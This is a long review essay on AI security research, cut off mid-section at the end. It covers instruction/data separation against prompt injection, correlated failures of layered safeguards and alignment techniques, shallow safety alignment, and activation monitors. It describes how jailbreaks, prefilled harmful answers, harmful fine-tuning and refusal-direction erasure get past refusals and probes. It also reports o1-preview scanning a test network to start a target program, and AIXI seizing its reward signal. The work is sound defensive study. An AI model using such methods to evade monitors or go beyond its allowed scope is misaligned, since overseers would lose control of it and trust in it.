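A trust boundary has to work while the model is running. The most important one separates instructions, which the model should follow, from data, which it should only read. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in data, for example by writing "forward this to everyone" in an email that the model should summarise. Computers reduce a similar danger by marking regions of memory as data that the processor must not execute.

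A transformer has no such marking by default. It looks up each token in the same table wherever the token comes from, so "forward" in the user's request and "forward" in a stranger's email start with the same vector. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compared the tokens in published system prompts with those in users' messages. Depending on the model, 62 to 82 percent of the system prompts' tokens also appeared in the messages.

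Developers often put special markers around data, but an attacker may be able to type the same markers. Attention then combines information from all sources. Leaving out the division into heads, it adds this to the vector where the model writes its answer:

update = sum over trusted tokens of (attention × content) + sum over untrusted tokens of (attention × content)

Once the two sums are in one vector, nothing in the architecture keeps them apart, so the model has to learn from examples which requests to obey.

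Pant and colleagues prove that such learning can't guarantee perfect protection. An attacker can express the same message in infinitely many ways, such as in other languages, in code or with meaningless strings added, and training covers only finitely many of them. Without a rule built into the architecture, correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. The proof doesn't establish how often attacks succeed or how hard they are to find.

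They also measured how different the internal activations for system prompts and user messages were in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference grew from 0.61 at the start to 0.91 at the eighth layer, then shrank to 0.76 at the last. This suggests the model partly separates the two kinds of text and then loses some of that separation. But system prompts and user messages also differ in subject and style, so the numbers don't measure how well the model tracks where text comes from.

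### Marking data with a rotation

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, gave the model a label that an attacker can't type. The surrounding software knows which text is data, and the model rotates the vector of every data token by 90 degrees before the first layer. It does this by splitting the vector into pairs of numbers and changing each pair:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

A token with the vector (3, 1) in an instruction therefore has the vector (−1, 3) in data, at a right angle to the original. Zverev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions, none containing attacks, so that they could learn to use the difference.

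The first test placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. ASIDE raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. It also made prompt injections hidden in data succeed less often, as these averages over six models show.

| Test | Ordinary model with markers | ASIDE |
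| --- | --- | --- |
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 36% |

The averages combine very different results. On the familiar StruQ attacks, the success rate fell from 47 to 8 percent for Qwen3 8B, but only from 44.3 to 43.7 percent for Llama 2 7B.

Other measurements suggest that the rotation itself was responsible. A simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions from data at the start of an ASIDE model. In an ordinary model, the two became easy to separate only after several layers. When Zverev and colleagues gave the hidden instructions unrotated vectors, the ASIDE model followed them almost twice as often.

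ASIDE does not provide the separation that Pant and colleagues' theorem requires, although they count it among the designs that do. The attacker can't change the label, but after the first step the rotated vectors pass through the same attention heads and residual stream as the instructions. Whether the model ignores a command in rotated text still depends on training, and ASIDE's remaining failures confirm that such commands can influence the model.

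### Later evaluations and boundaries in attention

*Semantic Overlays* (2026) calculates that ASIDE closed 48 percent of the gap between an ordinary model's separation score and a perfect one, and that the paper's own overlay method closed 96 percent without changing the model's weights.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, applied ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, a newer open model, and tested it as a tool-using agent. The model completed only 10 percent of the tasks in one benchmark and almost none in three others, because it rarely produced usable tool calls. Its accuracy on a difficult knowledge test was normal when the prompt contained only the question, but fell from 68 to 52 percent when the prompt also contained five worked examples. The researchers suspect that the cause was retraining all the weights on a narrow set of examples. Zverev and colleagues had tested ASIDE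 only on single requests without tools.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues put their own boundary in the attention heads. The software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the prompt's fixed formatting. Each head learns a gate between 0 and 1 for every pairing of these labels, and the gate multiplies the attention that one kind of token pays to another. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an email. If its gate for untrusted text is 0.1 and its gate for trusted text is 1, the request's share becomes:

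0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

Heads that mainly handle instruction-following can give the email almost no weight, while others still process it. Training changes only the gates, which are 18,432 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B. The model largely kept its abilities, including its accuracy with worked examples.

The researchers tested the gates by training another language model to write injections against different versions of the target. The table shows the best attacker's success rate against each version. SecAlign fine-tunes a model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions.

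| Model | No defense | SecAlign | Attention gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

This is a large improvement, but the attacker that practised against the gated GPT-OSS-20B had little to learn from, because only 3.2 percent of its attempts succeeded. A different attacker, with full access to the weights, eventually succeeded on half the test cases, using about three times as much computation as it needed against the undefended model.

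*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) labels each token with one of four levels of trust, from the operator's instructions down to external content, by adding a learned vector for that level to the token's own vector. The label can fade because the network rescales vectors to a standard size. If the label has length 1 and the token's vector grows from length 10 to 20, the label's share of the rescaled vector falls by about half.

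Zhang and colleagues therefore let the model learn to enlarge the label. They also reduce the attention from the model's answer to external content in every layer. They report that almost no attacks succeeded on four sets of injections, and that the defense withstood attacks designed with full access to the model.

Both attention methods still have a problem, because they label token positions but information moves between positions. When a model reads an email and begins its answer, some of the email's content enters the answer's vectors. Shilov, Yang and colleagues treat the model's own output as trusted, so no gate reduces that content when later tokens attend to it.

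Blocking all attention to untrusted text would stop this, but then the model couldn't summarise the email. Pant and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest either using separate encoders with a restricted connection between them or letting ordinary software decide which actions the model may take. The second option puts the trust boundary outside the network.

### Experts and sparse connections

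Some networks already have parts that look like compartments. A mixture-of-experts model such as GPT-OSS-20B replaces an MLP block with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. But developers usually train the router only to help the model predict text, and Roland and colleagues cite evidence that this training doesn't reliably assign subjects to different experts. The experts also share the attention heads and the residual stream, so one expert's output can affect every expert in later layers.

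Developers can assign the experts themselves, as in DEMix, a design that gives each kind of training data its own expert. Cloud and colleagues tried it on the children's stories, with one expert for labelled forest stories and another for everything else. Unless they had labelled every forest story, removing the forest expert made the model *better* at predicting forest stories. The other expert had trained on far more text, including all the unlabelled forest stories. In gradient routing, by contrast, the reserved neurons also help predict unlabelled text, which allows absorption.

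Experts can separate behaviours if gradient routing controls their training. Cloud and colleagues trained a simulated agent to move around a grid containing wanted and unwanted goals, with an expert for each kind. They could see which goal the agent reached in only some of the trials. When they used just the expert for the wanted goal, having this information for 5 percent of trials was enough to match other methods that had it for 30 percent.

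Another approach is to remove most of a network's connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit, or group of connected parts, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on its task, and deleting it severely reduced that performance.

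One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The other 32 are possible routes for influence in or out, and deleting the components could disturb whatever else uses them. A circuit for counting brackets has 283 such connections among six channels. Gao and colleagues also found that, in more complex tasks, the model still spreads some concepts over several parts that have other jobs too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the remaining weights have a recognisable function, but that one weight can take part in many circuits.

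A small circuit can also be easy to attack. The bracket counter averages a signal over all the text so far, so a long list dilutes the signal and makes the model close the wrong number of brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, then found that the same trick also works on ordinary models of similar ability. Sparse circuits help an auditor see how a part works and what it connects to, but they don't restrict what an attacker can send through those connections. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability.

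## Defense in depth when every layer depends on the same network

None of the protections described so far stops every attack, so developers combine several. Dung and Mai (2025) give the arithmetic in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A single protection that fails 1 percent of the time leaves a risk of 1 percent. Ten protections that each fail 10 percent of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided that harm requires all ten to fail and that they fail independently. But if all ten always fail on the same cases, the risk is 10 percent, the same as with just one of them.

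The argument for layering therefore depends on the unstated assumption that protections fail on different cases. This assumption is doubtful for neural networks because many safeguards (mechanisms in or around a model meant to stop harmful behaviour) read or change the same network's computations.

### How correlation reduces the benefit

Suppose one safeguard fails on a share p₁ of cases and another on a share p₂. The share on which both fail is:

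joint failure = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here r is the correlation between the two safeguards' failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it is exact for any two safeguards that face the same inputs. The table assumes that each fails on 10 percent of cases.

| Correlation r | Joint failure | Share of the first safeguard's failures that the second stops |
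| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.010 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 0.064 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0% |

A second safeguard is still useful at a correlation of 0.6, but a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than six.

Two safeguards can share weaknesses even when the correlation between their failures is low. If one fails on 3 percent of cases and the other on 72 percent, the correlation cannot exceed 0.11, even if the weaker safeguard fails every time the stronger one does.

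### Programs written independently

Software engineers relied on the same premise in multi-version programming, in which several people each write a program from one specification and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, then ran a million tests on every program.

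The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right results on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. Two programs that each fail once in a thousand tests would fail together about once in a million tests if their failures were independent. But joint failures were much more common than independence would imply, and on some tests eight programs failed at once.

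This can happen without the students copying each other. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. Suppose no program fails the easy half of the tests, and each program fails a random 20 percent of the hard half. Each program then fails 10 percent of all tests, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail 1 percent of them. Instead, they both fail 2 percent, because they both fail 4 percent of the hard half.

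Some supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

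### Seven safeguards around one model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how often safeguards for language models fail together. They mainly used Vicuna-7B, an open chat model whose refusals are fairly easy to bypass. An automated attack searched for prompts to get past each safeguard, using 100 harmful requests and three runs. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against each safeguard alone.

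| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The model's own refusals are the only protection | 74% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model rates as very improbable | 72% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks odd-looking text without using a model | 74% |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies the prompt from activations in an early layer | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the prompt from activations in a middle layer | 73% |
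| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote | 65% |
| Guard model | Uses a separate network to classify prompts and answers | 3% |

Only the guard model and, to a much smaller extent, the perturbation aggregator clearly reduced the attack's success. The guard model is also the only safeguard with a large network of its own, though its advantage may instead come from training designed for this job.

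The statement that two safeguards "fail together" can mean three things, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each of them.

| Quantity | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Shared vulnerable requests | Can an attacker get the same harmful request past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each? |
| Shared failures on a prompt | Do both safeguards let the same prompt through? |
| Failure of the assembled stack | How often does an attacker get past all the safeguards running together? |

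An attacker's success rate against each safeguard separately can differ greatly from the success rate against both together. Suppose one safeguard blocks only gibberish and another blocks only clearly worded harmful requests. An attacker might get every request past each safeguard separately by using a different prompt for each, but have no single prompt that passes both. The formula for joint failure applies only when both safeguards face the same prompt.

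### The baseline for shared vulnerability

Alotaibi and Ahmed first compared which requests succeeded against each safeguard. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Repeated runs of the attack on the model with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.620, so the correlations between safeguards aren't strong evidence of shared weaknesses. Only five pairs exceeded the 0.620 baseline, by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind that baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658.

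The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond what repeated attacks on the bare model would show. It doesn't show that the safeguards are independent either, since a correlation of about 0.6 is far from zero. The result held when one of the researchers relabelled many of the automatically graded answers by hand.

Most of the correlation arose because some requests are easier to get the model to answer than others, whichever safeguard is present. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this difficulty by how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model. Accounting for it reduced the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71 percent of the association. A second statistical method gave a figure of 83 percent.

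The six pairs that included the guard model had much lower correlations. The guard model failed on only 9 of 300 attempts (3 percent), so these correlations could not have exceeded about 0.13, and all six values are imprecise. The pair with the likelihood filter had a correlation of 0.110, close to the highest value possible for that pair, but the other five were between 0.014 and 0.063.

### The same prompts and the assembled stack

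Alotaibi and Ahmed next gave all the safeguards the same 800 prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Since a high correlation can mean that neither safeguard is blocking anything, the researchers recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. One of these was the token-anomaly statistic, the only safeguard that uses no model, so the experiment couldn't show whether a safeguard that doesn't depend on a network fails on different cases.

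Finally, they attacked the safeguards in combination and compared the results with a prediction based on the separate tests. For the prediction, they counted a request as successful only if it had got past every safeguard in the stack in those tests.

| Stack | Predicted attack success | Best single safeguard | Measured attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
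| Likelihood filter and anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Anomaly statistic and aggregator | 59% | 65% | 66% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-safeguard stack did better than its strongest member, but by less than half the amount predicted from the separate tests.

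Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions among the safeguards. Chance could also produce much of it. If two attacks on the unprotected model each succeed on 74 percent of requests, and their results have a correlation of 0.62, the formula above gives about 67 percent of requests on which both succeed. Combining separate tests would therefore give a predicted success rate of 67 percent even for a stack with no safeguards, where the true rate is 74 percent.

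Interactions between safeguards are a better explanation for the stack's effect on harmless prompts, since those tests involved no random search. The unprotected model refused 8 percent of the harmless prompts. When the safeguards ran separately, 60 percent of the prompts drew a refusal from at least one of them, but the seven together refused 83 percent. On a second set designed to test for excessive refusals, the stack refused 398 of 400 prompts. A developer can't predict how often a stack will refuse harmless prompts by testing its safeguards one at a time either.

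### What the experiment leaves open

How well a safeguard worked depended on the attack. A second automated attack, with about a thirtieth of the first attack's search budget, succeeded against the guard model 19 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the first. It succeeded less often than the first against every other safeguard.

The results also depended on the model. Without safeguards, the first attack succeeded on only about 15 percent of requests to Llama-2-7B-chat, which refuses more readily. The baseline correlation averaged 0.304, but its three estimates ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too widely to compare with the correlations for pairs of safeguards. Difficulty explained 34 percent of the association instead of 71 percent. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts. Without the guard model, 6.3 percent succeeded, slightly more than the 5.3 percent that succeeded when the refusal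 prompt was the only safeguard.

Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the shared network to cause joint failures, because a prompt that changes the model's behaviour might also mislead the safeguards that depend on it. Their data do not establish that the network is the cause, since the choice of requests and the automated grader could also contribute to the correlation between the safeguards' failures. A request's difficulty depends partly on the network, so difficulty is not a completely separate explanation. They suggest testing the network's role by changing it while keeping the safeguards the same. If the shared network is responsible, making its refusals more robust should lower the correlation.

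### Rules and model-based judges

Safeguards can fail together even when they use different networks. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied five gates that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before they run. One was a set of 174 hand-written rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Of the 1,119 test actions, 560 should have been blocked.

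| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would miss the same share of actions:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the gates' individual miss rates, which for two gates is the square root of their product. The two judges in the table are worth about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge about 2.1. Some gates could refer an action to a person. When Yang counted these referrals as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers and the rules with a judge 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

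A gate's accuracy was a poor guide to how many actions it caught that the other gates missed. An extra set of rules for cloud services reduced the rule gate's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but caught no action that any group of three judges had missed. Across the four possible groups of three judges, adding the original rules caught 86 missed actions in total, while adding the fourth judge caught 22.

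This supports combining safeguards that work in different ways, but Yang's measurements were too imprecise to establish that the rules and judges are independent. On a set of risky commands from another research team, the rules and a judge were about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang also developed the system that contains the rules, and some of the test actions had already been used to improve the rules.

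An independent gate has limited value if it misses too much. The rules missed 52.9 percent of actions involving cloud services and similar infrastructure. The study also did not test an attacker who adapted to the gates, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

The cause of the judges' joint failures is unclear here too. Difficulty explained between 31.8 and 61.8 percent of the joint failures beyond what independence would predict, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted referrals.

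### Failures shared by alignment techniques

The same question applies to the techniques that developers use, or might use, to make models behave as intended. Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions under which they might fail:

- Developers may be unwilling to pay the cost of the technique.
- AI abilities may become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models may learn early in training to pretend to share human goals.
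- AI systems may collude with each other.
- Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples may cause broad misbehaviour.
- Judging an answer may be about as hard as producing it.
- Models may apply their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | Rewards answers that people prefer | 5 |
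| AI feedback | Rewards answers that an AI prefers under written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | Uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Has two AI systems argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Changes activations linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Aims for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
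| Iterated amplification | Has people divide tasks among AI systems, then trains on the results | 2 |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training methods, and they share almost all their weaknesses. The only difference is that collusion between AI systems doesn't threaten training on human feedback alone. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the techniques' shared training process. They consider debate and representation engineering a promising combination because dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the table that threatens both.

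Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory. It contains no failure probabilities, so the correlation in the formula can't be calculated from it. Two techniques could share five failure conditions and still rarely fail together if those conditions are rare. Some entries in the table are also debatable. For example, iterated amplification is listed as safe from deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai warn in the accompanying text that its AI systems may be prone to both.

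Using several of these techniques would not necessarily create several layers of defense, even if they had different weaknesses. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training all adjust the same weights, producing one model that either refuses a request or answers it.

### Whether one network can contain several defenses

A transformer's layers are steps in one computation, not layers of defense. Each operates on the residual stream as the earlier layers left it. A layer of defense has to be able to stop harm after another protection has failed. Later transformer layers sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones, but nothing in the architecture makes them check whether a request is harmful.

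In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use "depth" in yet another sense, to mean how far into an answer safety training has an effect. They took harmful answers and compared the next-token probabilities of Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with those of the same models before safety training. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Safety training had mostly taught these models to begin with a refusal.

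A refusal at the start of an answer has a large effect on what follows. Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the test requests. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the figure to 2.1 percent, and the same change lowered Gemma-7B's from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. A model can therefore seem safe in ordinary tests even if safety training has changed little beyond the first words of its answers.

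The weakness appears when an answer doesn't begin with a refusal. When the chat models were given the start of a harmful answer, the chance that they would continue it rose from near zero to over 50 percent as that start grew longer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the first few tokens of an answer most, and six training steps raised the share of requests that Llama-2-7B-chat answered harmfully from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. Qi and colleagues argue that adversarial suffixes, changes to how the model samples its words, and fine-tuning all exploit this weakness.

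Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People rarely write training examples that start to help with something harmful and then refuse. When developers instead reward a model for its own answers, a model that nearly always starts with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning to learn from. Qi and colleagues therefore trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made the models more robust.

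Newer training can affect tokens much further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 across three models with the paper's method, compared with 3.3 with a standard method. The paper's method also made the models more resistant to attacks that get past the opening refusal.

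This gives the model more chances to stop, but they are not independent, because the same weights determine what happens at every sentence. If a model had an independent 10 percent chance of stopping at each of 20 sentences, it would complete only 12 percent of harmful answers. In practice, a prompt that suppresses refusal at one sentence may suppress it at the others. An attacker who can edit the model may be able to remove all these chances at once, for example by erasing a refusal direction or the few percent of weights that matter most for safety.

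### Monitors that read activations

A monitor outside the model can stop an answer even when the model doesn't refuse. Some monitors use a probe to read the model's activations. The probe and the code that acts on its output are separate from the model, so such a monitor can be a layer of defense, but it still depends on what the network represents.

A model's activations may contain signs of harm that a monitor can detect, even when the model has begun a harmful answer and would continue it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through an answer. A linear classifier distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones much better using the activations at these tokens than using those at the answer's own words. The two kinds of answer became easier to distinguish as the answer grew longer.

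However, an attacker can also change the activations that a monitor reads. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna-7B. It blocked none of the 300 prompts the first attack produced, because the attack had moved their scores into the range the probe classifies as harmless. The early-layer probe separated two harmless sets of text better than it separated harmful requests from harmless ones, so it was largely detecting the topic.

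A probe can also duplicate what the model already does. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but almost none of those would have succeeded without the probe. A monitor's block rate can therefore greatly exaggerate the protection it adds, though this result doesn't prove that the probe and the model's refusals rely on the same features.

Geometry gives one reason to expect some overlap. Suppose an attack moves the activations a distance d against the refusal direction, and c is the cosine similarity between that direction and the one a linear probe reads. The probe's reading falls by c × d. If the directions are perpendicular, this movement doesn't change the probe's reading, but an attacker who knows about the probe can look for a prompt that changes both readings.

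AI companies already combine activation monitors with other checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of its models. Activation probes run first, then a model reviews the activity, an AI agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and people respond. The later checks can examine evidence other than activations, but Yang's results suggest that several model-based reviewers may still miss the same cases.

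Activation monitors may become more important as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch by reading its text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

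Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's activations into text. But in December 2026, Lindsey wrote that these tools were not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defense.

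## Arguments over whether security is the right model for neural networks

Researchers disagree about whether security is a good model for neural networks. Some apply its principles to machine learning almost unchanged, while others think networks are so unlike ordinary software that a security engineer's instincts will be misleading.

### Three attempts to carry security over

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) goes through ten principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial. Eight are their design principles, and the other two are work factor (the resources an attack requires) and compromise recording (keeping reliable records of break-ins).

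| Principle | Papernot's advice for machine learning |
| --- | --- |
| Fail-safe defaults | Withhold answers when the model's confidence is low, and discard training updates that change its performance too much |
| Open design | Don't rely on hiding the model, since attackers can build a similar one from its answers |
| Separation of privilege | Let several parties train on their own data and share only the resulting updates |
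| Least privilege | Cut off access to the training data once training ends |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to the model and the origin of its data |
| Economy of mechanism | Prefer simple defenses, such as adversarial training |
| Least common mechanism | Give untrusted users a more robust model and trusted users a cheaper one |
| Psychological acceptability | Explain answers by pointing to similar training examples |
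| Work factor | Compare the cost of an attack with the attacker's resources |
| Compromise recording | Trace answers to the training data behind them |

Nearly all of this advice concerns the pipeline around a model. Adversarial training does change the weights, and one method for explaining answers uses the activations. That method finds the training examples whose activations are closest to those of a new input, and the system can withhold its answer if their labels differ. But none of the advice involves giving one part of a network fewer privileges than another.

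Papernot also noted that combining several models can make machine learning safer, whereas running several versions of an operating system usually makes a computer network harder to secure. In a method called PATE, many models train on separate shares of sensitive data and then vote, so one person's record can affect only one vote.

In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020), McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning wrote that Papernot's view focused too much on operating an existing system and too little on designing a secure one. They divided a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and listed 78 risks. They then adapted ten principles from a 2001 textbook on secure software.

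McGraw and colleagues argue that training data turns the idea of an attack surface "on its head". If developers collect data from public websites, an attacker can corrupt it before training begins, without touching the finished product. McGraw and colleagues therefore count three attack surfaces: the deployed system, the engineering process and the data sources. The 2007 definition of attack surface already included stored data that a system reads, but training data also determines how the system will treat everything else it reads.

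This advice also applies only outside the network, since it treats the whole trained model as one of the nine components. McGraw and colleagues apply least privilege to the phases of a project, so that users and the finished system have no access to the training files. They recognise that this isn't enough, because the weights still contain some of the confidential data. They suggest anonymising the data before training and watching for suspicious series of queries, neither of which restricts anything inside the model. They also warn that the boundaries between steps in a pipeline often make poor trust boundaries.

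*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the internals because fine-tuning changes a network's weights. The paper compares safety fine-tuning to patching, in which developers fix one jailbreak and attackers find a similar one. Its other comparison is to adding security to the internet's routing system, whose designers had not planned for dishonest network operators. A pretrained network can act on far more kinds of input than the examples used in safety fine-tuning cover.

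In one example, GPT-4o refused a request in Japanese for tools to break into a car, but answered when the request also asked for a reply in English. The Japanese wording was actually about damaging a car, but both requests used it, so the comparison is still valid.

Williams-King and colleagues' strongest analogy is with memory corruption, in which an attacker's data overwrites memory that controls a program. Decades of defenses for languages such as C failed to end these attacks, but languages such as Rust prevent most of the errors that make them possible. Williams-King and colleagues conclude that language models need a similar separation between instructions and data, and Pant and colleagues' 2026 theorem supports this conclusion. But they don't specify which parts of a network to change, and some of the designs Williams-King and colleagues recommend put the protection outside the network.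 For example, a network could supply a proof that its proposed action is harmless, which simple code could then check.

They predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers had more principled defenses. Whether they were right depends on what counts as winning. In the two public competitions, attackers got past every model at least once, but very few of their attempts against the most robust model succeeded.

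### The argument in four premises

Proposals like these rest on an argument that their supporters rarely set out in full:

1. An adversary searches for a system's failures.
2. Developers can state what the system is supposed to do.
3. They can divide it into bounded parts and give each part its own rights.
4. Habits learned in security predict which protections will work.

Someone can reject one premise without giving up the rest. For example, a network could face determined attackers and still have no parts to which anyone can assign rights.

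### Whether an adversary searches for failures

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why search matters in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by MIRI. A program that accepts a kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, that is only one in 10^2,300. A computer trying a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly never find one, but an attacker who understands the program might.

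Yudkowsky argues that any process that strongly favours particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never considered, and that this selection matters more than an attacker's hostility. His Arbital page *AI safety mindset* gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical AI that maximises a numerical reward. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that people would control the reward and use it to train the system. But AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the reward signal, so its own search for reward would defeat the plan without any outside attacker.

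In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) replies that the training process is not an adversary. If a security product blocks 99 percent of new attacks, attackers will adapt until it blocks almost none. But a training technique that gives a model good values 99 percent of the time doesn't become less effective with use. Pope considers such a technique very close to a full solution. If failures are independent, a developer who trained 50 models with it would still have about a 40 percent chance of at least one failure, though the risk for each model would stay at 1 percent.

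Pope accepts that some users search for ways to make a deployed model misbehave. He points out that ChatGPT itself did not steer ordinary conversations towards jailbreaks. He also argues that good values don't require perfect robustness, because torture or starvation could make any person act badly. He cares about whether a person or an AI tries to avoid such situations. But a chat model has little chance to avoid them, because the user chooses the prompt.

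A comment on the Arbital page distinguished two problems. Developers may train a system to maximise X and then find they didn't want X maximised, or they may train for X and get a system that pursues Y instead. The commenter accepted that the second problem is real but saw no argument that it resembles security. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently advanced system pursuing Y might pretend to pursue X, so checking it would be like checking a cipher against a clever opponent.

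A model can also search without being hostile. Williams-King and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to break into a program and retrieve a secret text. The program failed to start, so the model scanned the network, found the service that controlled the test programs and started the target program.

These cases involve different kinds of search.

| Who or what searches | Aim of the search | Does it adapt to a new defense? |
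| --- | --- | --- |
| A human attacker | Get past a safeguard | Yes |
| A training process | Improve a score | Only if the defense affects the score |
| A model doing a task | Complete the task | Possibly, if the defense gets in the way |
| A capable model with harmful aims | Pursue those aims | Probably, if it learns of the defense |

People do the searching when they alter a model's weights or attack it through inputs, so Pope's objection doesn't refute the first premise in those cases. The objection is stronger against treating all of training good values as a security problem. Pope agrees that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and Arbital agrees that the first line of defense should be an AI that doesn't want to cause harm. They disagree mainly about how likely training is to create an adversary by accident.

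### Whether developers can state the intended behaviour

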